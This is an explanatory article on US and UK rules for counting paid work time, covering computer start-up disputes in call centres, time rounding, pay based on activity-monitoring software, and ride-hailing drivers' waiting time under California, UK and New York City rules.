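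Staff at Customer Connexx had no fixed desks. They had to find a free computer, turn it on or wake it, log in and open the timekeeping program before they could clock in. At the end of a shift, they clocked out first and then logged off or shut the computer down. Several of them sued for overtime. The workers estimated that starting up took 6.8 to 12.1 minutes on average, and that logging off and shutting down took 4.75 to 7.75 minutes (Bybee, 2022, *Cadena v. Customer Connexx LLC*, the first of two appeal rulings in the case).

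Connexx's other rules widened the gap. In the second *Cadena v. Customer Connexx LLC* ruling, Berzon (2024) describes evidence that staff risked warnings or dismissal if they weren't ready for calls when their shift began. They could not clock in seven or more minutes early, and Connexx rounded their time to the nearest quarter hour. Someone who clocked in six minutes early therefore lost those six minutes as well as the start-up time. Staff could ask for corrections, but there was evidence that when a slow computer had made someone late, supervisors could only restore the scheduled start time and could not add time from before the shift.

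The workers' averages may be too high. Berzon lists 14 people's estimates of their combined start-up and shutdown time, which range from a few seconds to 30 minutes. The midpoints of these estimates average about 7 minutes and the upper ends about 11, while the averages in the earlier ruling add up to at least 11.5. All of these figures come from memory, and Connexx had no record to check them against because its clock was not running. Under *Mt. Clemens*, workers can rely on a reasonable estimate when the employer's records are inadequate.

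### Why start-up counted as work

The trial judge at first ruled for Connexx, reasoning that it had hired people to answer calls, not to turn on computers, and that it could have switched from the electronic clock to another way of recording time without affecting the calls. The judge therefore compared start-up to waiting in line at an ordinary time clock, which employers usually don't have to pay for.

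The Ninth Circuit reversed this in 2022. Bybee agreed that clocking in might not be integral to the job, but thought the judge had examined the wrong activity. Workers took customers' calls through a program on the computer, which also held the scripts and customer information. They couldn't take a call without starting the computer, so starting it met the "integral and indispensable" test that the Amazon screenings had failed. It was also the first principal activity of the day, so paid time began then and included waiting for a slow machine.

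Bybee called the timekeeping program a "red herring". Because the program ran on the computer, Connexx could start counting time only once the computer was on, but that did not affect when the work began.

Shutdown was a harder question because workers don't need to shut down a computer to take calls. The court left the trial judge to decide whether shutting down was a task in its own right, which depended partly on whether Connexx had told workers to do it. The court also limited its ruling to workers who used the employer's computers at a central workplace.

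### The de minimis rule

The trial judge then ruled for Connexx again, this time because the minutes were too few to matter. The workers argued that the de minimis rule was no longer good law. In *Sandifer v. U.S. Steel Corp.* (2014), the Supreme Court had refused to apply it to a provision about changing clothes, which it described as being "all about trifles". The Ninth Circuit held in 2024 that *Sandifer* concerned only that provision and that the rule survived for ordinary overtime claims. The employer has to prove that the rule applies, and courts in the Ninth Circuit weigh three factors:

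- how regularly people do the extra work
- how much time it adds up to
- how hard it would be in practice to record

When courts decide whether a short period of work must be paid, they consider how regularly it occurs and how easily it can be measured, as well as its length. Berzon notes that most courts have treated about ten minutes a day as de minimis, but there is no fixed limit. In *Lindow v. United States* (1984), government employees spent seven or eight minutes a day on average reading a logbook and talking to the previous shift. They lost because they didn't always do this before work, and the time was hard to separate from socialising. In *Peterson v. Nelnet Diversified Solutions* (2021), call-centre staff spent only about two minutes starting their computers, but they did it every shift and the time was easy to estimate. The Tenth Circuit held that the de minimis rule did not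 excuse their employer from paying for it.

The sums look different over a year. Take a hypothetical employee who earns $16 an hour, works five shifts a week for 50 weeks and already has 40 hours on the clock each week. Every unrecorded minute is then overtime, at $24 an hour. For ten-minute starts, the calculation is:

10 minutes × 5 shifts × 50 weeks = 2,500 minutes, or 41 hours 40 minutes

| Start-up time per shift | Unrecorded time in a year | Overtime pay |
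| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 minutes (*Peterson*) | 8 hours 20 minutes | $200 |
| 6.8 minutes (workers' lower average in *Cadena*) | 28 hours 20 minutes | $680 |
| 10 minutes | 41 hours 40 minutes | $1,000 |
| 12.1 minutes (workers' higher average in *Cadena*) | 50 hours 25 minutes | $1,210 |

Ten unrecorded minutes a day add up to more than a full working week each year. As at Tyson, though, people who work under 40 hours a week even with the extra minutes would be owed no overtime.

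Total unrecorded time can't be the only test, because almost any amount becomes substantial over a long enough period. Even ten seconds per workday adds up to about 42 minutes a year. Regularity is a more useful test, because a clock that always starts after the computer does undercounts work time every day.

Connexx workers started up their computers before every shift. The trial judge called this work irregular because the long delays came unpredictably. Berzon replied that the work itself was regular, and that variation in its length affects how hard the time is to record. Some estimates of the total time were high enough for a jury to find it substantial.

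Recording the start-up and shutdown time did not look difficult. Connexx could have asked people to swipe their security badges just before starting a computer, or put a clock on the wall near the desks. Its worry that a wall clock would leave it paying people to chat or visit the toilet is a weak objection, because they can also do those things after clocking in on a computer. The court said the only difference would be that the wall clock captured start-up and shutdown. It did not award the workers anything, and sent the case back for a trial on the disputed facts.

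### Remote workers and the first program of the day

The Ninth Circuit had left open the question of remote work. A federal trial court in the Southern District of Ohio addressed it in September 2025 in *Lott v. Recker Consulting, LLC* (2025). Kiara Lott and 130 others who joined the lawsuit answered patients' calls for healthcare providers from home, on laptops their employer supplied. Judge Douglas Cole held that their workday starts when they open and begin using the first program they need for the job, and ends when they close the last one.

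| Not working time under *Lott* | Working time under *Lott* | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turning on or waking the computer | Opening the phone system | Email |
| Entering a password and confirming the login | Opening the program that guides each call | Microsoft Teams |
| Opening the timekeeping program | Opening the telephone directory | |
| Connecting to a secure network | Opening patients' medical records | |
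| Shutting down or locking the computer | | |

As an exception, the employer has to pay for the wait if an update or a technical fault keeps someone from working after the shift was due to start.

Cole accepted that turning on a computer was indispensable, because the workers couldn't do their jobs without it. But he thought the appeals courts in *Cadena* and *Peterson* had neglected the other half of the test, which is whether an activity is integral to the work. A computer is clearly an integral tool, but in Cole's view the test applies to activities. Turning on a computer only makes other uses possible, from answering patients to playing Sudoku.

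The next table shows how much the choice of starting point can matter for a hypothetical remote worker whose shift begins at 8:00 and whose employer rounds time to the nearest quarter hour.

| Time | Step | What starts here | Minutes before the shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7:46 | Turns on the computer | Working time under *Cadena*, if it applied to remote work | 14 |
| 7:52 | Opens the telephone directory | Working time under *Lott* | 8 |
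| 7:56 | Clocks in | The employer's record | 4 |
| 8:00 | Takes the first call | Paid time after rounding | 0 |

*Lott* therefore doesn't automatically accept the time clock's record. In this example, the employer would owe pay for the eight unpaid minutes unless they were de minimis. Cole postponed the de minimis question because neither side had shown how much time remained in dispute. For some people, it may be very little. Lott clocked in before opening the phone system more than 95% of the time, although she may have opened other work programs first.

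### Arguments for and against the line in *Lott*

Cole's best argument concerns people who use their own computers. Suppose an employee turns one on at six in the morning to read the news and later uses it to connect to the employer's system. If the workday began when the computer was turned on, the employer might owe pay from six o'clock. Opening a work program is much better evidence that someone has begun to work, and the software can record when it happens.

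But the Ninth Circuit had expressly excluded personal computers from its ruling, and the laptops in *Lott* belonged to the employer. A narrower rule could deal with the example by counting start-up only when people turn on a work computer to begin a shift.

The distinction between tools and activities is less convincing. Butchers must be paid for sharpening their knives before work, even though they could also use the knives to cut their lunch. Starting a work laptop prepares a tool in much the same way. Cole replied that opening particular programs can count as preparing tools, but that turning on the machine is too general a step. However, the programs can't open until the machine is on.

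The start of the workday also depends on the order in which workers open their programs, and Lott could open hers in any order. If the worker in the table had clocked in first and opened the directory at 7:57, the day would have started five minutes later under *Lott*, even though the preparation and the calls were the same.

Very little of this reasoning depends on working at home. If turning on a computer isn't integral to answering calls in a spare bedroom, it is hard to see why it would be in an office. Cole said that remote work raised special considerations, but he also rejected the reasoning of *Cadena* and *Peterson* outright, so employers with ordinary offices will probably cite the ruling too. The US Department of Labor had taken the opposite view in a 2008 fact sheet on call centres. Its example of the day's first principal activity is starting the computer to download work instructions.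 Cole found the fact sheet unpersuasive, partly because it was written long before remote work became common.

In October 2025 Cole allowed the workers to seek an early appeal because reasonable people could disagree about the answer (Bloomberg Law, *Remote Call Center Workers Can Seek Early Review of Novel Ruling*, 2025). The federal appeals court that covers Ohio accepted the case in April 2026 (Sixth Circuit, *In re Kiara Lott*, 2026). The Department of Labor supports the workers, and told the court that people who need computer systems for their jobs must be paid for getting them ready, including starting machines that the employer provides (Morse, *DOL Backs Call Staff In 6th Circ. Boot-Up Pay Appeal*, 2026). In July the employer filed its reply, arguing that it does not have to pay for start-up and login time (Morse, *Call Center Tells 6th Circ. Boot-Up Time Not Compensable*, 2026).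 The appeal appears to be undecided as of early December 2026.

In November 2026 the Mayo Clinic agreed in a settlement to pay about $900,000 to staff who help patients make appointments. It had required them to work before and after their shifts without pay, according to *Attorney General Ellison secures $900K settlement with Mayo Clinic* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Cawley (2026) reports in *Money for nothing* that the money is for time spent starting up and logging in to work devices. The settlement shows that these minutes can be expensive, though it doesn't decide which legal rule is right.

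### Rounding that mostly goes one way

Lott and the others also challenged their employer's rounding, and Cole let that claim continue. Federal rules allow rounding if it balances out over time, as the Connecticut court assumed it would. The employer's analysis of six workers gives some idea of whether it did.

| Worker | Shifts | Average effect per shift | Total effect on pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
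| Lott | 119 | Lost 2.02 minutes | −$60.01 |
| Hall | 17 | Gained 1.53 minutes | +$6.50 |
| Butler | 28 | Lost 1.79 minutes | −$12.53 |
| Parker | 85 | Lost 0.73 minutes | −$15.51 |
| Watkins | 380 | Lost 0.88 minutes | −$88.62 |
| Jamison | 280 | Gained 0.48 minutes | +$33.60 |

Together, the six people lost $136.57 over 909 shifts, or a little over half a minute's pay per shift. Cole thought six was too few to prove a pattern, but saw a reason to expect one. The rounding rule was neutral by itself, but the employer's other policies encouraged people to clock in at times when rounding saved the employer money.

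For a shift starting at 9:00, workers gained a few minutes if they clocked in at 8:52 or earlier and lost a few if they clocked in between 8:53 and 8:59. Until 2022, the handbook told them to clock in no more than ten minutes early, so they gained time if they clocked in from 8:50 to 8:52 and lost it during the other seven minutes. The next handbook cut the limit to five minutes, so every early start within the limit lost time. Workers could in theory regain some of that time by arriving a few minutes late, but the employer could discipline them for it.

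### Pay based on keyboard and screen activity

Disputes over computer start-up time are mostly about the start and end of the workday. Software that tracks keyboard and screen activity can miss work at any time of day, since it treats computer inactivity as a sign that nobody is working.

Carol Kraemer, a finance executive, challenged such a system in *Kraemer v. Crossover Market*, filed in May 2021. Jodi Kantor and Arya Sundaram described her experience in the *New York Times* in August 2022. Her employer paid her $200 an hour, but only for the minutes in which its software detected active work. The software did not register reading printouts, doing calculations on paper or thinking, and it did not always record the time she spent mentoring the more than a dozen people she supervised. To be paid for offline work, she had to get it approved as "manual time".

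The lawsuit ended in November 2021 after Kraemer joined a motion to dismiss it. No court decided whether the software had undercounted her work, or whether paying her on that basis was illegal.

Manual entries can fill the gap if people can use them freely, but each one takes effort and needs a manager's agreement, while the software credits typing automatically. Connexx's correction forms had a similar weakness. Berzon cites evidence that a manager urged staff to use the forms less, and that a supervisor warned one worker about having too many clock-in problems.

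Under US law, an employer that knows or should know that people entitled to overtime are working extra hours can't leave those hours unpaid just because nobody claimed them. Bybee quotes a federal regulation that extends this rule to work done at home. So a gap in an activity log doesn't by itself mean that the employer owes nothing for that time. The rule may be little help to senior managers, many of whom are exempt from overtime rules.

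Kantor and Sundaram also reported on social workers at UnitedHealth Group, a health insurance and services company. According to a former supervisor, the company's software marked them as idle while they were counselling patients in drug treatment facilities, because they weren't typing. Low keyboard activity could affect pay and bonuses there. This is one person's account and doesn't show how often it happened, but counselling someone properly usually involves no typing, so the software would tend to record it as idle time.

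The opposite error is to record activity when nobody is working. In 2024 Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to look as if they were working, according to a Bloomberg report based on the bank's regulatory disclosures. People can fake activity with software or with a mouse jiggler, a cheap device that keeps the pointer moving. We can't tell from this case how many others do so without being caught.

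Messick's two faults can therefore occur in the same record. Suppose a social worker types for five hours and counsels patients for two. The software records five of the seven hours, or 71%. A colleague who types for five hours and runs a mouse jiggler for two gets credit for seven. The record ranks the colleague higher, although the social worker did two more hours of work.

An employer can count more of the work done away from the keyboard by letting the software wait longer before it marks someone as idle. This would include short pauses to think or read, but also more coffee breaks, and it would still miss a social worker's two-hour counselling session. Better detection of fake input would remove the two hours faked with a mouse jiggler, but it wouldn't add the counselling session. To count that session, the employer needs a record from outside the computer, such as an appointment book,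 or has to accept what the social worker reports.

The narrow rule is easier to defend for routine data entry, because most of that work is done at the keyboard. It also means the employer doesn't have to question people about every hour they spend at home. The rule is a poor basis for paying managers or counsellors, whose jobs require talking to people, and the undercount will tend to be largest for those who spend the most time talking.

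## Ride-hailing drivers' time between trips

Uber's and Lyft's apps can log a driver's whole shift, unlike Customer Connexx's clock, which couldn't record start-up time. Researchers, including UC Berkeley (2024) in a study of US drivers, usually divide the shift into three phases: waiting for a request, driving to the passenger and carrying the passenger. New York City requires companies to record the position and status of each available car at least once a minute. The dispute is therefore about which of the recorded hours count as work.

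### Engaged time in California

California voters approved Proposition 22 in November 2020. It classifies app-based drivers as independent contractors and gives them an earnings guarantee in place of the ordinary minimum wage. The guarantee depends on "engaged time", which Counsel Stack's *California § 7463* (2020) defines as the time from when a driver accepts a request to when the driver completes it. This includes driving to the passenger but not waiting for a request. It also excludes time after the customer cancels and all time on trips the driver abandons.

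Counsel Stack's *California § 7453* (2020) sets out the guarantee. For each pay period of up to 14 days, the company adds up the driver's earnings, leaving out tips, and compares them with a floor:

floor = 1.2 × minimum wage × engaged hours + mileage rate × engaged miles

If the driver earned less than the floor, the company pays the difference. The mileage rate, which is meant to cover vehicle expenses, is $0.37 in 2026, according to the California State Treasurer's Office.

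The extra 20% on top of the minimum wage makes up for some unpaid waiting, but it makes up for all of it only if the driver is engaged for at least 83% of the shift (1 / 1.2), or 6 hours 40 minutes out of eight hours. Before the vote, the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2020) told voters that the guarantee covered time spent driving "but not time spent waiting".

### Logged-in time in the UK

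In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court decided that Uber's London drivers were "workers", a legal status that carries rights to the minimum wage and paid holiday. It then had to decide when they were working. An employment tribunal had found that a driver was working whenever three conditions held:

- the driver had the app switched on
- the driver was in the territory where they were licensed to use it
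- the driver was ready and willing to accept trips

Uber argued that drivers worked only while carrying passengers or, failing that, only once they had accepted a request, since they could ignore or decline requests. The Court replied that people can be free to refuse particular jobs and still be obliged to do some work. Uber's welcome material described logging on as "going on duty", and the app logged drivers off for ten minutes if they repeatedly declined requests. The Court thought the tribunal could reasonably see being logged off as a penalty for not accepting enough work, and upheld its finding.

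The ruling depended on how Uber ran its app at the time, so it doesn't make waiting on every app working time.

### New York City's formula

New York City's pay rules cover drivers' waiting time indirectly. Since 2019, the city has set a minimum payment for each Uber or Lyft trip, based on rates per minute and per mile. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) explains that the city raises those rates to cover time without a passenger by dividing them by the utilization rate, the share of all drivers' logged-in time spent carrying passengers. Driving to a pickup counts as logged-in time but not as passenger time.

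In the commission's example, drivers are logged in for two million hours and have passengers for one million, so the utilization rate is 50%. A trip worth $20 at the basic rates then pays $40.

Since August 2025 the city has used separate rates for time and distance:

minimum trip pay = minutes × basic minute rate / 0.533 + miles × basic mile rate / 0.685

The second divisor is higher because trips with passengers account for 68.5% of drivers' miles but only 53.3% of their time, since drivers can wait without moving.

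### An eight-hour day under the three rules

Suppose a driver is logged in for eight hours. The driver waits for three hours, spends one hour driving to passengers and carries them for four, which makes five engaged hours. To isolate the effect of the rules, the table uses the same hypothetical minimum wage of $20 an hour for all three, and treats it as New York's basic time rate. It also assumes that:

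- the driver uses one app, meets all three conditions from *Uber v Aslam*, and has no cancelled trips
- the driver earns only the guaranteed minimum
- tips, vehicle costs and mileage payments are left out

| Rule | Hours paid | Pay for the day | Pay per hour logged in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposition 22 | 5, at 120% of the minimum wage | $120 | $15.00 |
| *Uber v Aslam* | 8 | $160 | $20.00 |
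| New York City | 4 with passengers, equivalent to about 7.5 (4 / 0.533) | $150 | $18.76 |

The New York figure is slightly below $20 because this driver carries passengers for 50% of the day, less than the 53.3% in the formula. A driver with passengers for 4 hours 16 minutes would get the full $20.

If the driver stays online for a ninth hour and gets no requests, the driver earns pay for that hour only under the rule from *Uber v Aslam*. Pay per logged-in hour falls to $13.33 under Proposition 22 and $16.68 in New York. New York's formula covers waiting time for drivers as a group, but it underpays those who wait longer than average and overpays those who wait less. The average used in the Tyson Foods case had the same weakness.

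The gap between California and New York is wider at actual 2026 rates. California's minimum wage is $16.90, according to the National Law Review, so drivers are guaranteed $101.40 for five engaged hours, or $12.68 per hour logged in. The guarantee is higher in cities with a higher local minimum wage. New York's per-minute rate, including utilization, is $0.681, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Industry Notice #26-03* (2026). Drivers there earn at least $163.44 for four hours with passengers, or $20.43 per hour logged in. Both places also require pay for mileage, and many drivers earn more than the minimum.

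### Earnings with and without waiting

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, calculated UK Uber drivers' hourly pay both ways. UK law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that had made such requests for drivers, and analysed over 1.5 million trips by 258 volunteers between 2016 and 2024.

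They divided each driver's weekly net payments from Uber by the hours worked. Average pay for 2020 to 2024 was £29.46 an hour when they counted only the time from accepting a request to dropping off the passenger, and £15.98 when they included waiting. Both figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs. Both calculations use the same payments, so the ratio implies that drivers were engaged for about 54% of their logged-in time (15.98 / 29.46).

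The choice of hours also affects the trend. In 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently from trip to trip. The researchers compared average pay in the years before and after, adjusted for inflation:

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay per engaged hour | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Pay per hour logged in | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

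Most of the fall came from longer waits, which the first measure can't detect. The study does not show that dynamic pricing caused the fall, because passenger demand and the number of drivers may also have changed.

The drivers volunteered through a campaigning organisation, so they may have had more problems with Uber than most. According to BBC News' *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, the organisation commissioned the study and is run by James Farrar, a former Uber driver who has campaigned for the company's drivers. The data also come only from Uber, so if a driver left the Uber app on while working through another app, the study would count that time as waiting but leave out the money earned.

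Uber said it did not recognise the figures and that every driver is guaranteed at least the national living wage, the UK's minimum wage for adults, according to Global Payroll Association's *[UK] Uber drivers' earnings cut after changes to 'dynamic pricing' algorithm*. Binns and colleagues write that Uber still pays drivers only for driving to passengers and carrying them, despite the Supreme Court's ruling. If the guarantee covers only those hours, a driver could receive the minimum wage for five of them and still average less than it over an eight-hour day.

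Slee (2026), in *Toronto Ridehail Charts*, found that the share of logged-in time ride-hailing drivers in Toronto spent carrying passengers fell from 60% in 2022 to 50% in 2025, then recovered to about 56% in 2026. Slee calls the fall an effective pay cut of 16%, which a measure of pay per passenger hour would not have shown.

### Drivers who use several apps

Companies argue that a logged-in driver may be waiting for a competitor's passengers too. In *Uber v Aslam*, Uber said that such a driver can't be at its disposal. The Supreme Court found this point difficult and held that the answer depends on whether drivers could realistically offer themselves to anyone else. If Uber had so much of the market that they could not, their waiting was working time for Uber. The Court had seen no evidence that another app of this kind was operating in London when the tribunal heard the case in 2016.

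The Employment Tribunal's *Bandi and others v Bolt decision* (November 2024) covers drivers for Bolt, another ride-hailing company. It applies the same three conditions and adds a fourth, that the driver is not "multi-apping", or using more than one operator's app at the same time. The tribunal didn't decide what happens when drivers are multi-apping because the drivers had not asked it to.

BBC News' *Bolt drivers win right to holiday and minimum wage* reports Bolt's claim that nine in ten of its drivers use several apps. This figure doesn't show how much of the drivers' waiting time falls outside the ruling. Someone who runs two apps only on Saturday nights is counted among the nine in ten, but the fourth condition excludes only their waiting time on those nights.

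Drivers' ability to wait on several apps at once is a good reason not to make every company pay in full for the same hour. If the driver in the eight-hour example spent all three waiting hours on two apps, and both companies paid for them in full, the driver would be paid for 11 hours. But it is a weaker reason to pay nothing, because the driver is still waiting and both companies benefit from having a car nearby. Each company could pay for half of the three hours, bringing the total back to eight, but they would need to share login data or give it to a regulator.

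A rule that counted all logged-in time would overcount work if a driver left the app on at home with no intention of accepting a trip. Requiring drivers to be ready and willing is meant to exclude such cases, but the log doesn't record willingness. A driver who refuses every request is probably not willing, but if no requests arrive, there are no responses to judge by. Counting only engaged time avoids this problem because accepting a request is a clear event.

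The main reply is that if waiting costs a company nothing, it can put more drivers on the road and offer passengers quicker pickups at the drivers' expense. One of 15 drivers in a workshop held by Binns and colleagues complained that "it doesn't cost Uber anything" to have them all out at once. Paying for waiting would give companies a reason to match the number of drivers to demand, though they might do this by limiting when people can log in.

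A company may also be able to change when work starts by relaxing its rules. Two of the Bolt drivers knew that the company no longer required them to accept a minimum share of requests. The Employment Tribunal's *Bandi and others v Bolt press summary* (2024) explains that, from then on, they became workers only when they accepted a trip. This makes some sense because drivers who can refuse every request without a penalty are freer while they wait, though they still earn nothing during that time.

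Bolt is appealing, and the hearing will probably be in October 2027, according to *Bolt drivers' claim*, a page by the drivers' lawyers, Leigh Day. The UK is also consulting on employment status until January 2027, according to Wonkhe's *Delivery app students could get the minimum wage* (2026).

### How New York's formula encouraged lockouts

New York City intended its formula to discourage companies from taking on too many drivers. More idle drivers would lower the utilization rate, which would raise the minimum pay for every trip. But companies could also raise the utilization rate by stopping idle drivers from logging in, because the formula counts only time on the app.

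The old rules made this especially worthwhile near one threshold. Each January, the commission calculated the previous year's utilization rate. If it was at least 53%, the formula used 58% for the following year; otherwise, it used the actual rate starting in March.

Suppose drivers carry passengers for 1 million hours a year and are logged in for 1.9 million. The utilization rate is 52.6%, and the formula uses that figure. If the companies block 20,000 hours of waiting, about 1% of logged-in hours, the total falls to 1.88 million and the rate rises to 53.2%. The formula then uses 58%, which lowers the minimum pay for each trip by about 9% (52.6 / 58 ≈ 0.91).

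Uber and Lyft restricted drivers' access to their apps in 2019 and again in 2024. David Do, who then headed the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission, testified in March 2025 that the main purpose of the 2024 lockouts was to "artificially inflate the utilization rate", as recorded in citymeetings.nyc's *driver lockouts and proposed rule changes* (2025). The commission says the companies kept taking on new drivers while locking out drivers who had already started their shifts. Some drivers reported losing nearly half their income, according to the commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026). The formula no longer counted the time that locked-out drivers spent in their cars waiting to get back online.

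A lockout at one company could also lead to lockouts at the other. Drivers who were shut out could switch to the other company's app, which would increase the number of idle drivers there and give that company a reason to lock drivers out too.

The city changed the rules in June 2025, with effect from August:

- The formula now uses fixed rates of 53.3% for time and 68.5% for distance. They come from May 2023 to April 2024, the most recent 12 months without lockouts.
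- The commission no longer updates the rates automatically each year, and can change them only after public consultation.
- Companies must give drivers 72 hours' notice before restricting their access on a given day.
- Once drivers have logged in, companies must let them stay available for 16 hours. The period restarts after eight hours offline.
- Each violation carries a $500 fine, with exceptions for cases such as licensing problems or too many refused requests.

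The new divisors raised the minimum pay per minute from $0.605 to $0.659. The minimum per mile fell from $1.414 to $1.241, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay Rates*, even though the commission had raised its estimate of drivers' expenses. The minimum therefore rose for trips in slow traffic and fell for trips averaging more than about 19 miles an hour.

Uber and Lyft objected that the access rules interfere with how they run their businesses. Lyft also warned that higher pay would raise fares, reduce demand and leave drivers with less work. The commission replied that it had heard such warnings for almost seven years without seeing enough evidence for them. Trips rose by 4.9% between December 2024 and December 2025, although demand might have grown faster without the change.

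Fixing the utilization rate removes the immediate reward for lockouts, but it also removes the automatic penalty for having too many drivers. If the share of time drivers spend with passengers fell to 45%, the formula would cover only about 84% of their logged-in time (45 / 53.3) until the commission changed the rate. Under the old rules, the formula would have switched to 45% the following March. The commission plans to keep publishing the actual rate, and companies must now record when and why they prevent a driver from logging in. One of the listed reasons is "supply management", so the city can check how much waiting time lockouts have removed from the count.
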